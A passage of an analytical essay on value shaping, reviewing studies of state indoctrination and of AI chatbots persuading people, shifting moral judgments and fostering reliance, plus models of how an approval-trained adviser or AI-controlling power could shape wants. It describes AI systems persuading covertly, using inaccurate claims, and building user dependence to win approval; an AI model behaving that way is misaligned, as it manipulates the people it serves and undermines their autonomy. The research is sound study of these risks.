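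Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They saw China as more democratic, but had more doubts about unconstrained democracy and free markets, as the government intended. These attitudes moved by about 10–20% of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a student from the middle of her group to between the 54th and 58th percentile.

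Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of students without the intended view who would adopt it because of the new books. The median rate across their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. They cite an earlier estimate of 3–8% for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

The government did not get everything it wanted. The table compares how often certain terms appeared in the old and new textbooks with what happened to students' attitudes. The new books were about a fifth longer.

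| Topic | Example of a term | Uses in old books | Uses in new books | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Supervision | 30 | 116 | More trust in officials |
| Political institutions | Democracy | 11 | 282 | China seems more democratic |
| Economy | Market economy | 208 | 67 | More doubts about free markets |
| Identity | Chinese ethnic group | 1 | 100 | No significant change |
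| Environment | Environmental protection | 0 | 4 | No significant change |

Repetition was clearly not enough, since students' sense of national identity barely changed even though the books covered it far more. Their attitudes to the environment even shifted slightly in the wrong direction, perhaps because they thought protecting it would slow economic growth.

Students also do not seem to have been giving the answers they thought safe, since 65% of them rated their trust in local government at three or below on a five-point scale, and the effects were no different among students who disliked taking risks.

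Much of the change was in students' beliefs rather than their values. A student who trusts officials more may want honest government as much as before but now think she has it. Students who had used the new books knew more about China's local elections, so some of the change may have come from learning facts. Doubts about democracy are closer to a change in values, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When the researchers gave a paper version of the survey to 347 students who had not answered the first one, the results on trust in officials and on markets were similar, but the result on whether ordinary people can be trusted to choose their leaders was quite different.

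The new textbooks had no clear effect on students' political behavior, though students at a university in Beijing had few chances to act politically. In a broader survey of educated Chinese adults, people who trusted local officials more were less likely to join protests or refuse to pay taxes. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that if the same link held for their students, the new textbooks would make them 15–20% less likely to do either. This is speculative, because trust may not be what keeps people from protesting. If trust does have that effect, shaping people's values could also make them less likely to resist whatever the government does next.

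Peking University students are also unusual. They are very good at learning what is in textbooks, which might exaggerate the effect, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which might reduce it.

### Growing up under the Nazis

Nazi schools went much further. They taught racial hatred across the whole curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible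 for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money.

About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended, met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After allowing for education and other characteristics, the gap was 5.8 percentage points. The effect extended beyond extremists, because the 1930s group's average score on seven questions about Jews was 0.35 points higher than other people's average of 3.15.

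Germans born in the 1920s were also more hostile to Jews on average, but the men were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

Nazi indoctrination had most success where antisemitism was already common. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier antisemitism in each place by the share of votes that antisemitic parties won in elections between 1890 and 1912. They estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4.3 percentage points in towns where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8.3 points where they had won a tenth of the vote.

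The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town explained none of the extra hostility among people who grew up there under the regime. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations probably caused most of it. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Every town had Nazi schools, so they could not compare towns with and without them, and children of that decade also lived through a war and a defeat. The Chinese study gives stronger evidence that the teaching itself made the difference.

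Around nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when they were surveyed. We don't know how many had been in 1945. Some may have believed what they learned at school and given it up over the next fifty years, so the teaching may have had a larger effect at first than the surveys show.

### What 45 years did to adults in East Germany

Both studies are about people who were young when the state tried to change their values. The managed population also includes adults, and the best evidence about adults comes from the division of Germany. East Germans lived under a Communist government until 1990, while West Germans, who had shared a country with them until 1945, did not.

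*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) uses a German household survey with about 11,400 responses from the West and 7,000 from the East. In 1997 and 2002, the survey asked who should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar income, education and work to answer that this was only or mostly the state's job. East Germans' lower incomes therefore do not explain the difference.

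Deliberate shaping may explain only part of this gap. The East German government taught its ideology through schools and television, but people may also have got used to a state that looked after them. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln name both causes but cannot say how much each contributed. The two causes correspond to Zwarthoed's two channels for influencing future generations.

Another possible explanation is that people who disliked state control had left the East. About three million people moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But the gap between East and West narrowed from 1997 to 2002 even among people who answered the survey both times. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that the gap would not have narrowed in this group if it had come only from differences in who stayed.

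The gap was largest among older people. It was only 3 to 11 points, depending on the question, between East and West Germans born after 1975, but 21 to 49 points between those born in 1930 or earlier, who were already in their mid-teens or older when Soviet occupation began. So growing up with other values does not protect adults from shaping, at least if it continues for decades. Age still seems to matter, since on some questions the gap was largest among people born between 1931 and 1945, who spent most of their youth as well as their working lives under Communism.

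### How long the changes last

The gap between East and West shrank by between 2.3 and 6.9 points from 1997 to 2002, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about two-thirds of this to people changing their minds, and the rest to younger people replacing older ones. They calculated that if the gap kept shrinking at the same rate, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification, between 2010 and 2030.

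That now looks too optimistic. When the survey questions were repeated in 2017, the gap had narrowed much more slowly than before, and on care for the sick the gap was still almost ten points. People who had answered in all three years had hardly moved closer together since 2002, and most of the remaining change came from one generation replacing another. Generational replacement may not close the gap completely either, because on two of the five questions young adults born after reunification were more likely to favour the state if their parents had lived in East Germany.

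The German evidence on antisemitism suggests something similar. Voigtländer and Voth found that towns where people born in the 1930s were especially likely to be committed antisemites also had more antisemitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975. The old election results explained only part of this pattern. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth 2012), a working paper on the same surveys, also reports evidence that parents pass these attitudes on to their children.

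A state that shapes one generation may therefore influence later ones without further effort, even after it collapses. But this is far from value lock-in. Germans born in the 1940s were less than half as likely to be committed antisemites as those born a decade earlier. Later Germans could move away from Nazi teaching partly because the Nazis no longer ran the schools. None of these studies shows what happens when the party that shaped people stays in power and keeps correcting them.

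### When people don't want what censors keep from them

Censorship can also keep people from developing a desire they might otherwise have had. Chen and Yang, who both worked on the textbook study, tested this in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing over 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet.

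Access alone changed very little. About half of the students who received it never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then spent a few months encouraging some students to read foreign news, partly by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about stories on one of these sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement stopped, and their knowledge, beliefs, political attitudes and stated intentions changed.

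Adaptive preferences are usually hard to study because nobody can observe a want that a person doesn't have. Nussbaum had to infer one from Jayamma's not protesting about her wages. In Beijing, the researchers removed the obstacle and found that most students still didn't want what it had blocked. They then showed that students could be led to want it more.

Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes he couldn't reach, most of the students showed no interest in banned writing even when they could read it. They were more like the future people in Zwarthoed's example, who have a store of seeds but have never seen a tree. An AI holder that wanted to stop people from reading its critics might therefore not need to keep banning them.

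Baber could reply that the students had preferred uncensored news all along, since they chose it once they knew what it was like. The experiment fits her account as well as Elster's. But on either account, the students' initial lack of interest was a poor guide to what they would want later.

Whether censorship caused this lack of interest is less clear. Many students who have always had an open internet don't read foreign political news either, and the experiment had no comparison group that grew up without censorship. The encouragement also shaped the students, and outsiders' approval doesn't make their later wants more authentic. But the students could stop reading at any time, and they continued after nobody was paying them to. People in the managed population could not leave the holder's programme so easily.

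The experiment suggests a way to test whether a population's contentment is as settled as it looks. Someone independent of the holder would have to give people a reason to try a vote or an opposition newspaper for a few months, then see whether they kept it up. Just offering these things and counting how many people accept would not be enough. The effects of a small trial might not spread by themselves. Chen and Yang found that students passed on some of what they had learned, but the effect was small.

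### Planners and parents

This evidence only partly supports Lewis's view that the educators of the past achieved little of what they planned. Three years of new textbooks changed some of the opinions the Chinese government wanted to change, and the effects of a Nazi childhood were still visible half a century later. But neither state came close to the control Lewis feared from his Conditioners, and both failed with most of the people they tried to persuade.

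Lewis gave much of the credit for such failures to mothers, nurses and the children themselves. Families do seem to have mattered, but they did not always resist. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth member whom Voigtländer and Voth quote, wrote that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents were brave enough to oppose the regime and pass their opposition on. Few parents were that brave. In towns with a long history of antisemitism, parents were more likely to confirm what the schools taught.

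Pressure from a state can also make people hold on to what the state wants them to give up. Cantoni and colleagues cite research by the economist Vasiliki Fouka showing that American attempts to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century, which included banning German from schools, backfired. A school that taught every class the same lesson could not easily adjust it for children whose families would react badly to it.

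## What AI systems have been shown to do to people's values

Unlike a school lesson, a chatbot can answer each person's objections as she makes them. An AI holder could use one to change a woman in the managed population in at least four ways. She could come to believe that elected councils achieve nothing. She could turn against a particular policy, such as holding council elections next year. She could decide that citizens have no right to a say, which would change her moral values. Or she could stop wanting a say for herself. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, someone who believes councils achieve nothing may want a vote even more, so that she can reform them.

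Researchers have measured changes of all four kinds, though the title of a study doesn't always show which kind it measured.

### Political attitudes and the beliefs behind them

The most extensive evidence concerns political attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also supported the research.

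In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how much further AI systems moved participants' ratings than each group of human persuaders did.

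| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

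Most of these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. AI systems limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's views more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders made things up.

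This suggests that much of the change in attitudes came through changes in belief. Other research shows that AI systems can change beliefs in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which such conversations increased it.

People who support a policy because of false claims may still care about the same things as before but be wrong about how to get them. Zwarthoed's welfarist counts only the preferences people would have with the relevant information, so an AI holder that relied on false claims could not say it had satisfied those preferences. This objection would be harder to make against a holder that selectively used only true claims, since people might keep the same preferences after hearing what the holder left out.

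The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered when the researchers contacted them again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, the researchers found no effect of either AI or the fundraisers on new donations.

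One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to an AI holder's opponents, but people in the managed population would use its assistants every day. Suppose each conversation adds 12.9 points, the effects add up, and each fades at a steady rate to 1.9 points over ten months. Someone who had one conversation every ten months would never move more than about 15 points. Someone who had one a week would move more than 100 points within about ten weeks, which is impossible on this scale, so either later conversations add less than the first or most of the fading happens early. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

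*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports an experiment with two chatbots, one designed to increase support for defence spending and the other to reduce it. Both worked, but neither changed how much people wanted to spend on schools, crime prevention, science or the environment. The chatbots seem to have changed people's attitude to one issue. A change in a general value, such as how much people cared about safety, would probably have changed some of the other answers too.

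### Moral judgments after five minutes of conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experimental attempt to change people's moral judgments in both directions. The participants were 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. They rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and said how much punishment the person deserved.

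After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text. For four of the scenes, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to change the participant's mind without saying so. It pushed participants who had rated the scene below 5 towards a stricter judgment, for instance by raising harms they might have overlooked, and those who had rated it above 5 towards a more lenient one, for instance by mentioning the pressure the person in the scene was under. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four scenes, the control, a second chatbot talked about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

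Participants rated each scene again right after the conversation, and 47 rated them once more 14 to 16 days later. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who had scenes in all three conditions and completed the follow-up.

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later | Effect sizes (straight after, two weeks later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58, 2.27 |
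| More lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 0.74, 1.04 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | No significant change |

The effect sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, which measures a change relative to how much scores vary. Researchers often call anything above 0.8 large. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 2.07, not 2.27. All 47 people who came back had scenes in the lenient condition, where their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

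The immediate changes are good evidence that something in the conversations affected people's judgments, since ratings of the control scenes didn't change over the same five minutes. But the control conversations weren't about the scenes. Talking through a scene with anyone might make people less sure of an extreme rating, and the chatbot always pushed them towards the middle of the scale. To separate the effect of discussion from that of persuasion, researchers would need a chatbot that discussed the same scenes without taking a side.

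The evidence that the changes lasted is weaker. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew over two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. People who give an extreme rating also tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. In the control condition, ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly between the second and third occasions, while those in the lenient condition stayed about level. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap the chatbot had produced.

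The study's overall comparison doesn't solve this problem, because it counts any move in the intended direction as a success for the scenes the chatbot discussed. That includes ordinary drift towards the middle, whereas rises and falls in the control scenes cancel out. On this measure, the chatbot's effect after two weeks was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). Because the study had so few participants, the result needs to be replicated in a larger one before anyone relies on it.

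Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude from these ratings that participants were unaware of its influence. They may well have been, but the researchers did not ask them whether they had noticed it, and people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

Even if the students didn't notice the influence, it may not have been covert in Colburn's sense, because they might have kept the same reasons after finding out. A student who had come to judge the teacher with the ruler more strictly might say that she hadn't thought before about how the boy would feel, and the chatbot's instructions would not make that a worse reason.

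The paper's title refers to moral values, but the researchers measured judgments about particular acts. A student could care about fairness as much as before and still judge the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressure on him. If the conversations had changed deeper values, we might also expect people to want different punishments, but punishment ratings changed little and inconsistently. Teng and colleagues point out that they instructed the chatbot to change judgments of immorality, not punishment, and that people may decide on punishment by a separate process.

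### Changes in values when nobody tries to persuade

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly, with a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Their 200 American participants read about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay where one's partner preferred to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions.

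For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the systems to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Seven of the descriptions concerned personal values, such as independence and achievement, and ten concerned social values, such as tradition and care for others. Each person's score was their average rating for personal values minus their average rating for social values. Compared with reading the text, talking to an AI system raised this score by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the system (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the increase came from success and power, which Schwartz groups as self-enhancement. For example, a woman who gave personal values an average of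 3.5 and social values an average of 4.5 would have a score of −1. An increase of 0.4 would bring her to −0.6, so she would still rate social values higher, but by less.

By the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The whole session usually took about half an hour, so the effect was very brief. Rahman and colleagues think the conversations changed which values people had in mind, not how they ranked their values in general. They cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, that still had effects four weeks later.

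A brief change can still have lasting consequences. Someone who accepts a job while thinking mostly about success may live in another city for years. If an AI holder's assistant were present whenever people made important decisions, the holder could influence what they did with their lives without changing their lasting values. Bykvist's test and Colburn's condition would both be hard to apply, because these people's values would be much the same as before.

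The three systems came from different companies, but all shifted people's values in the same direction. This is a problem for Steingrüber and Baum's proposal that people should be able to choose between AI systems with different values, because the available systems may influence them in similar ways. Participants' opinions of the systems also did not predict whose values shifted, so people might not know which system to avoid.

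The experiment is limited because participants were advising strangers and had nothing at stake themselves. It also compared a conversation with an AI system only to reading a text. A thoughtful friend who asked the same questions might have the same effect, and few people would object to a friend's influence.

### What people want for themselves

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial that came closer to measuring what people want in their own lives. The researchers instructed participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and assigned each of them to discuss personal topics, other topics, or whatever they liked. At the start, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. About 43% of the conversations on personal topics involved emotional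 support and empathy, compared with about 10% of those in which people chose the subject.

According to the paper's full title, emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it. Daily use of the system was enough, without anyone arguing that they should want something different. Children similarly learn to like the world they are left, which Zwarthoed distinguishes from deliberate teaching. The change in AI users' preferences could come from learning or just from habit, as with Elster's farmer.

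Whom people confide in could matter a great deal in the managed population. If a woman took her worries to the holder's assistant instead of her sister, she would hear less disagreement with the holder, and her sister would hear less about what was wrong. But coming to prefer talking to the assistant is a much smaller change than giving up a lifelong wish for a say in government.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

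Experiments can't show how often AI systems affect people's values in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors worked at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. Anthropic was studying its own product, using its own data and models to classify the conversations. The team published its classification instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants.

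Sharma and colleagues count a value judgment as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. She knows the facts and believes the forest matters, but a conversation with an AI assistant pressures her, without her realising it, into thinking economic needs should come first. Her judgment would be equally distorted if the assistant pressured her in the other direction.

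Since a transcript doesn't usually reveal what someone really values, one study instead measured the potential for distortion, meaning how much users handed moral judgments, or the understanding of their own values, over to the AI. In mild cases, users occasionally asked for its opinion but still decided for themselves. In moderate cases, they regularly relied on it to tell them what was right, for example by asking if they were good people. In severe cases, they systematically left moral judgment to it.

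According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgments, one in 210 had moderate potential, and one in 70 had mild potential. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential.

These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, and over 95% of them were within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, including "none", so a moderate case could be rated severe, or the reverse, and still count as within one level.

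Many of the severe cases concerned relationships. Users described arguments with their partners, and Claude called the partner manipulative or toxic and told the user to leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. This is quite different from an AI holder's twenty-year programme, because the users began the process themselves. But asking for advice is not the same as agreeing to have one's values changed, and a holder might change people's values more easily if they already wanted its assistants to tell them what was right.

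In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgment had clearly become distorted. They warn that this doesn't mean it never happened. Their method could detect a case only if the user realised something had gone wrong and told Claude in the same conversation. The study therefore measures how often people gave an AI system the opportunity to replace their values, but not how often the system replaced them.

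The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments got a higher share of thumbs up than average, but those in which a user's judgment seemed to have become distorted got a lower share than average. The lower share is less informative than it looks, because the signs of distortion the researchers used often included regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly.

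The higher ratings suggest that approval is an unreliable measure of whether an assistant is treating people well. These users seem to have liked having someone else decide, just as Carroll and colleagues' imaginary Alice was satisfied with the assistant that soothed her worries about her health. Companies train their systems on people's preferences between responses. Using prompts written to invite this kind of reliance, Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict such preferences. Choosing the responses it scored highest made little difference to how often Claude took over users' judgments, so the training signal neither clearly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

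The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. The assistants may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Longer periods, children and people who can't leave

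The managed population would face twenty years of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up ran much longer than the other experiments, but it measured how much of the effect of brief conversations remained up to ten months later, not the effect of continued conversations. The trial of daily use lasted four weeks, and nobody has used an AI assistant for nearly as long as East Germans lived under Communism.

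The experiments on political attitudes, moral judgments and value priorities tested only adults. They provide little evidence about how an AI tutor would affect a child who learns to read with it and asks it why people vote, since she would have fewer settled opinions. An experiment that tried to change children's values over several years would be hard to justify, so researchers may have to compare children whose schools adopt AI tutors at different times, as Cantoni and colleagues did with textbooks.

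These studies also changed the views of only a few people at a time. Participants then went back to friends and newspapers that the researchers had not influenced, which may be one reason the effects faded. If an AI holder changed everyone at once, a woman's friends might confirm what her assistant had told her. The persuasion experiments did resemble the managed population's situation in one respect, since each participant heard from one persuader and no opponent replied. In an ordinary election, rival parties could use the same AI systems to argue back.

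None of the experiments gave the persuader control over people's livelihoods. Participants could stop talking, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid them for their time whether or not they agreed. An AI holder that also paid people's incomes might influence them much more, because disagreeing with it would feel risky. Or it might get only outward agreement, or make people more stubborn, as American schools seem to have done with German-Americans. An experiment with small payments could not show which would happen, because the participants would still have other ways to make a living.

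## Whether those who control AI have reason to shape wants, and what restrains them

An AI holder that could change what people want might see no reason to, because it could simply ignore people who can't resist it. If it did change their wants, it would likely be to save resources by getting them to want cheaper things, to win support for its policies, or to keep them using its products.

### Cheaper provision when goods are plentiful

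If AI makes almost everything cheap, shaping people's wants saves a holder very little relative to what it has. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, shaping cut the average cost of satisfying a person from 10 units to 7.8. That saves about a tenth of the resources of a holder with 20 units per person, but only about a thousandth for a holder with 2,000, which might therefore not bother to shape wants.

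But some things would stay scarce. Kulveit and colleagues describe a growing economy in which land, energy and raw materials become too expensive for ordinary people, because AI systems also need them and may use them more efficiently. In the same economy, virtual entertainment and drugs that improve people's mood could be very cheap. A holder would then have a lot to gain from changing people's wants, since people who are happy with virtual gardens would leave more land for data centres.

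A say in government would also stay scarce, because granting it reduces the holder's control, however rich the holder is. Abundance might remove the motive to stop people from wanting fine clothes or good medical care, but it doesn't remove the motive to stop them from wanting land or a say in government, both of which the managed population wanted at first.

A holder without competitors can leave people their land without falling behind. But Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI partly to keep up with one another militarily and economically, and a state competing in this way might regard every field and power station it reserves for people as a disadvantage.

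### Winning support for policies

A government that needs votes has a more obvious reason to shape opinion. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. In each period, the elite learns which of two policies it prefers, which can change with circumstances, and decides how far to shift public support between them. Shifting opinion takes resources, and a shift twice as large takes more than twice as many.

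In the model, whenever the elite shifts public opinion, it shifts it towards an even split rather than towards as large a majority as possible. It does this because, if it later prefers the other policy, it can then create a majority for it by persuading only a few people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people support the policy the elite wants now, that the elite is equally likely to want either that policy or its alternative next time, and that getting its way is worth 1. If moving opinion by a share *x* costs 25*x*², getting from 80% to an even split would cost 25 × 0.3² = 2.25. That is more than winning is worth, so the elite leaves opinion alone. If AI lowers the cost to 5*x*², the elite does best by reducing support for its current policy from 80% to 70%. This costs 0.05 now and cuts the cost of a later reversal from 0.45 to 0.20.

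Kunievsky also argues that, when persuasion is cheaper, the elite moves opinion at least as far towards an even split in a single step as it otherwise would. The proof holds the elite's expectations about later periods fixed, but simulations in which persuasion stays cheap support the same conclusion.

The model covers people's support for policies but not whether they are content. An elite in the model gains nothing by lowering people's hopes, and it tends to create a public in which half the people oppose whatever it does. The elite also has to win a majority, which an AI holder with a fully managed population would not. The political motive is therefore strongest earlier, while the holder still needs people's votes or cooperation. At that stage, it might shape their views so that they let it become independent of them.

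### Keeping people's attention and approval

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody designed the calculator to make people spend more time using it. They think most AI products are different because the firms that sell them profit from engagement. Many of these products also learn about their users, who meanwhile get less practice at the tasks the products do for them.

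This motive can conflict with the first one. A firm wants its customers to desire more of what it sells, whereas a holder that supports a population wants people to be satisfied with less. If people's only income is what the holder pays them, the holder can't profit much by selling to them, since it would only be getting its own money back.

A system can still make people dependent when its owner has nothing to gain from it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk and whose reward is the user's approval. At first a woman checks the driving directions her assistant gives her. They are usually right, and a year later she follows every turn without thinking. Oberman writes ε for the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the adviser either gives its most useful answer or gives a slightly less useful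 one that makes her more reliant. After a reliance-building message, the share becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question it less and so rate it more highly.

In the paper's example, a reliance-building message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser counts each round 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the 14 later rounds add only about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser just answers. In a 16-round session, the later rounds add about 0.102, so it starts to build reliance. With the same numbers but no end to the conversation, it would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice nearly half the time.

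The adviser and its reward are the same in both cases, so a developer that tested the adviser only in short conversations would find nothing wrong. Checking its messages individually might not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the woman would have done anyway. Oberman finds that an external limit on the adviser's influence caps how much control she can lose, and that erasing its influence often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice she has already followed.

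Oberman leaves changes in people's wants to future work, and the example's figures don't come from measurements of real users. The assumption about approval has some support, since Claude users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had largely handed over their moral judgments. If the model is roughly right, ordinary training for approval could put a system in a good position to change what people want, even if nobody at the company planned it.

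### Coming to prefer dependence

Margondai and colleagues predict that long reliance on AI can end in "preference inversion", in which people experience their dependence as a preference. They use the term only for someone who prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately herself, and denies or plays down the loss. It doesn't cover a woman who lets an assistant do her taxes and knows she has forgotten how to do them.

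People in the managed population might lose the ability to judge a government. Someone who had asked her assistant about every political question for years might be unable to form an opinion without it, and might insist that she had never needed to. The holder could have brought this about without arguing against democracy.

So far this is only a hypothesis. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that people lose skills, such as a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI for several months then found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopies done without it. They acknowledge that several of the studies they cite are preprints or show only correlations. Evidence that people have lost a skill also doesn't show that they have come to prefer being without that skill.

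They propose comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't, and regularly making both groups work unaided. Their theory predicts that a person's unaided performance will hold up for a while and then fall sharply. If it declined steadily instead, their idea of a threshold would be wrong. Researchers would have to follow individuals, because the group's average could decline smoothly if people reached the threshold at different times. To test preference inversion, they would also have to ask people whether they wanted to keep delegating and what they thought they had lost.

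### Drift that nobody plans

Societies could also drift away from what is good for their members without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states may neglect citizens they no longer need, and they extend this argument to culture, by which they mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media.

Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. Some spread because they are useful, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But communities that adopted very harmful ones tended to lose out to others, and those ideas and customs often disappeared with them. If AI systems write, recommend and exchange most of what people read and watch, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it. People slowly learned to be wary of spam, but AI systems could try out new versions of an idea much faster than people could learn to be wary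 of them.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned partly from this material. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much to spread the character because they found it interesting. The example shows how a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but not that it could do so without people's help.

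Kulveit and colleagues also warn that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. Taxing AI profits to give everyone an income makes people depend on the government, and regulating AI-made culture to protect their values gives the government influence over how they see the world. Both are obvious ways to help a managed population, but they would also increase the power of whoever runs the state.

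It is harder to say when a culture has drifted from people's interests, because people's wants would drift with it. Kulveit and colleagues judge a society mainly by how well it gives people what they want. They recognise that culture forms those wants, but reply that one can still study how different cultures affect welfare. That is true if welfare includes something besides satisfied wants, but a subjective welfarist denies that it does.

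### Value lock-in

Value lock-in, unlike drift, would stop people's values from changing. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by what is likely to happen. Before lock-in, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others. The lock-in they are most concerned about would last for at least millions of years. They prefer not to define it by whether anyone could change the values, because it is hard to say whether someone is able to do what others created her not to want to do. The same difficulty applies to the duty to leave people able to revise their aims.

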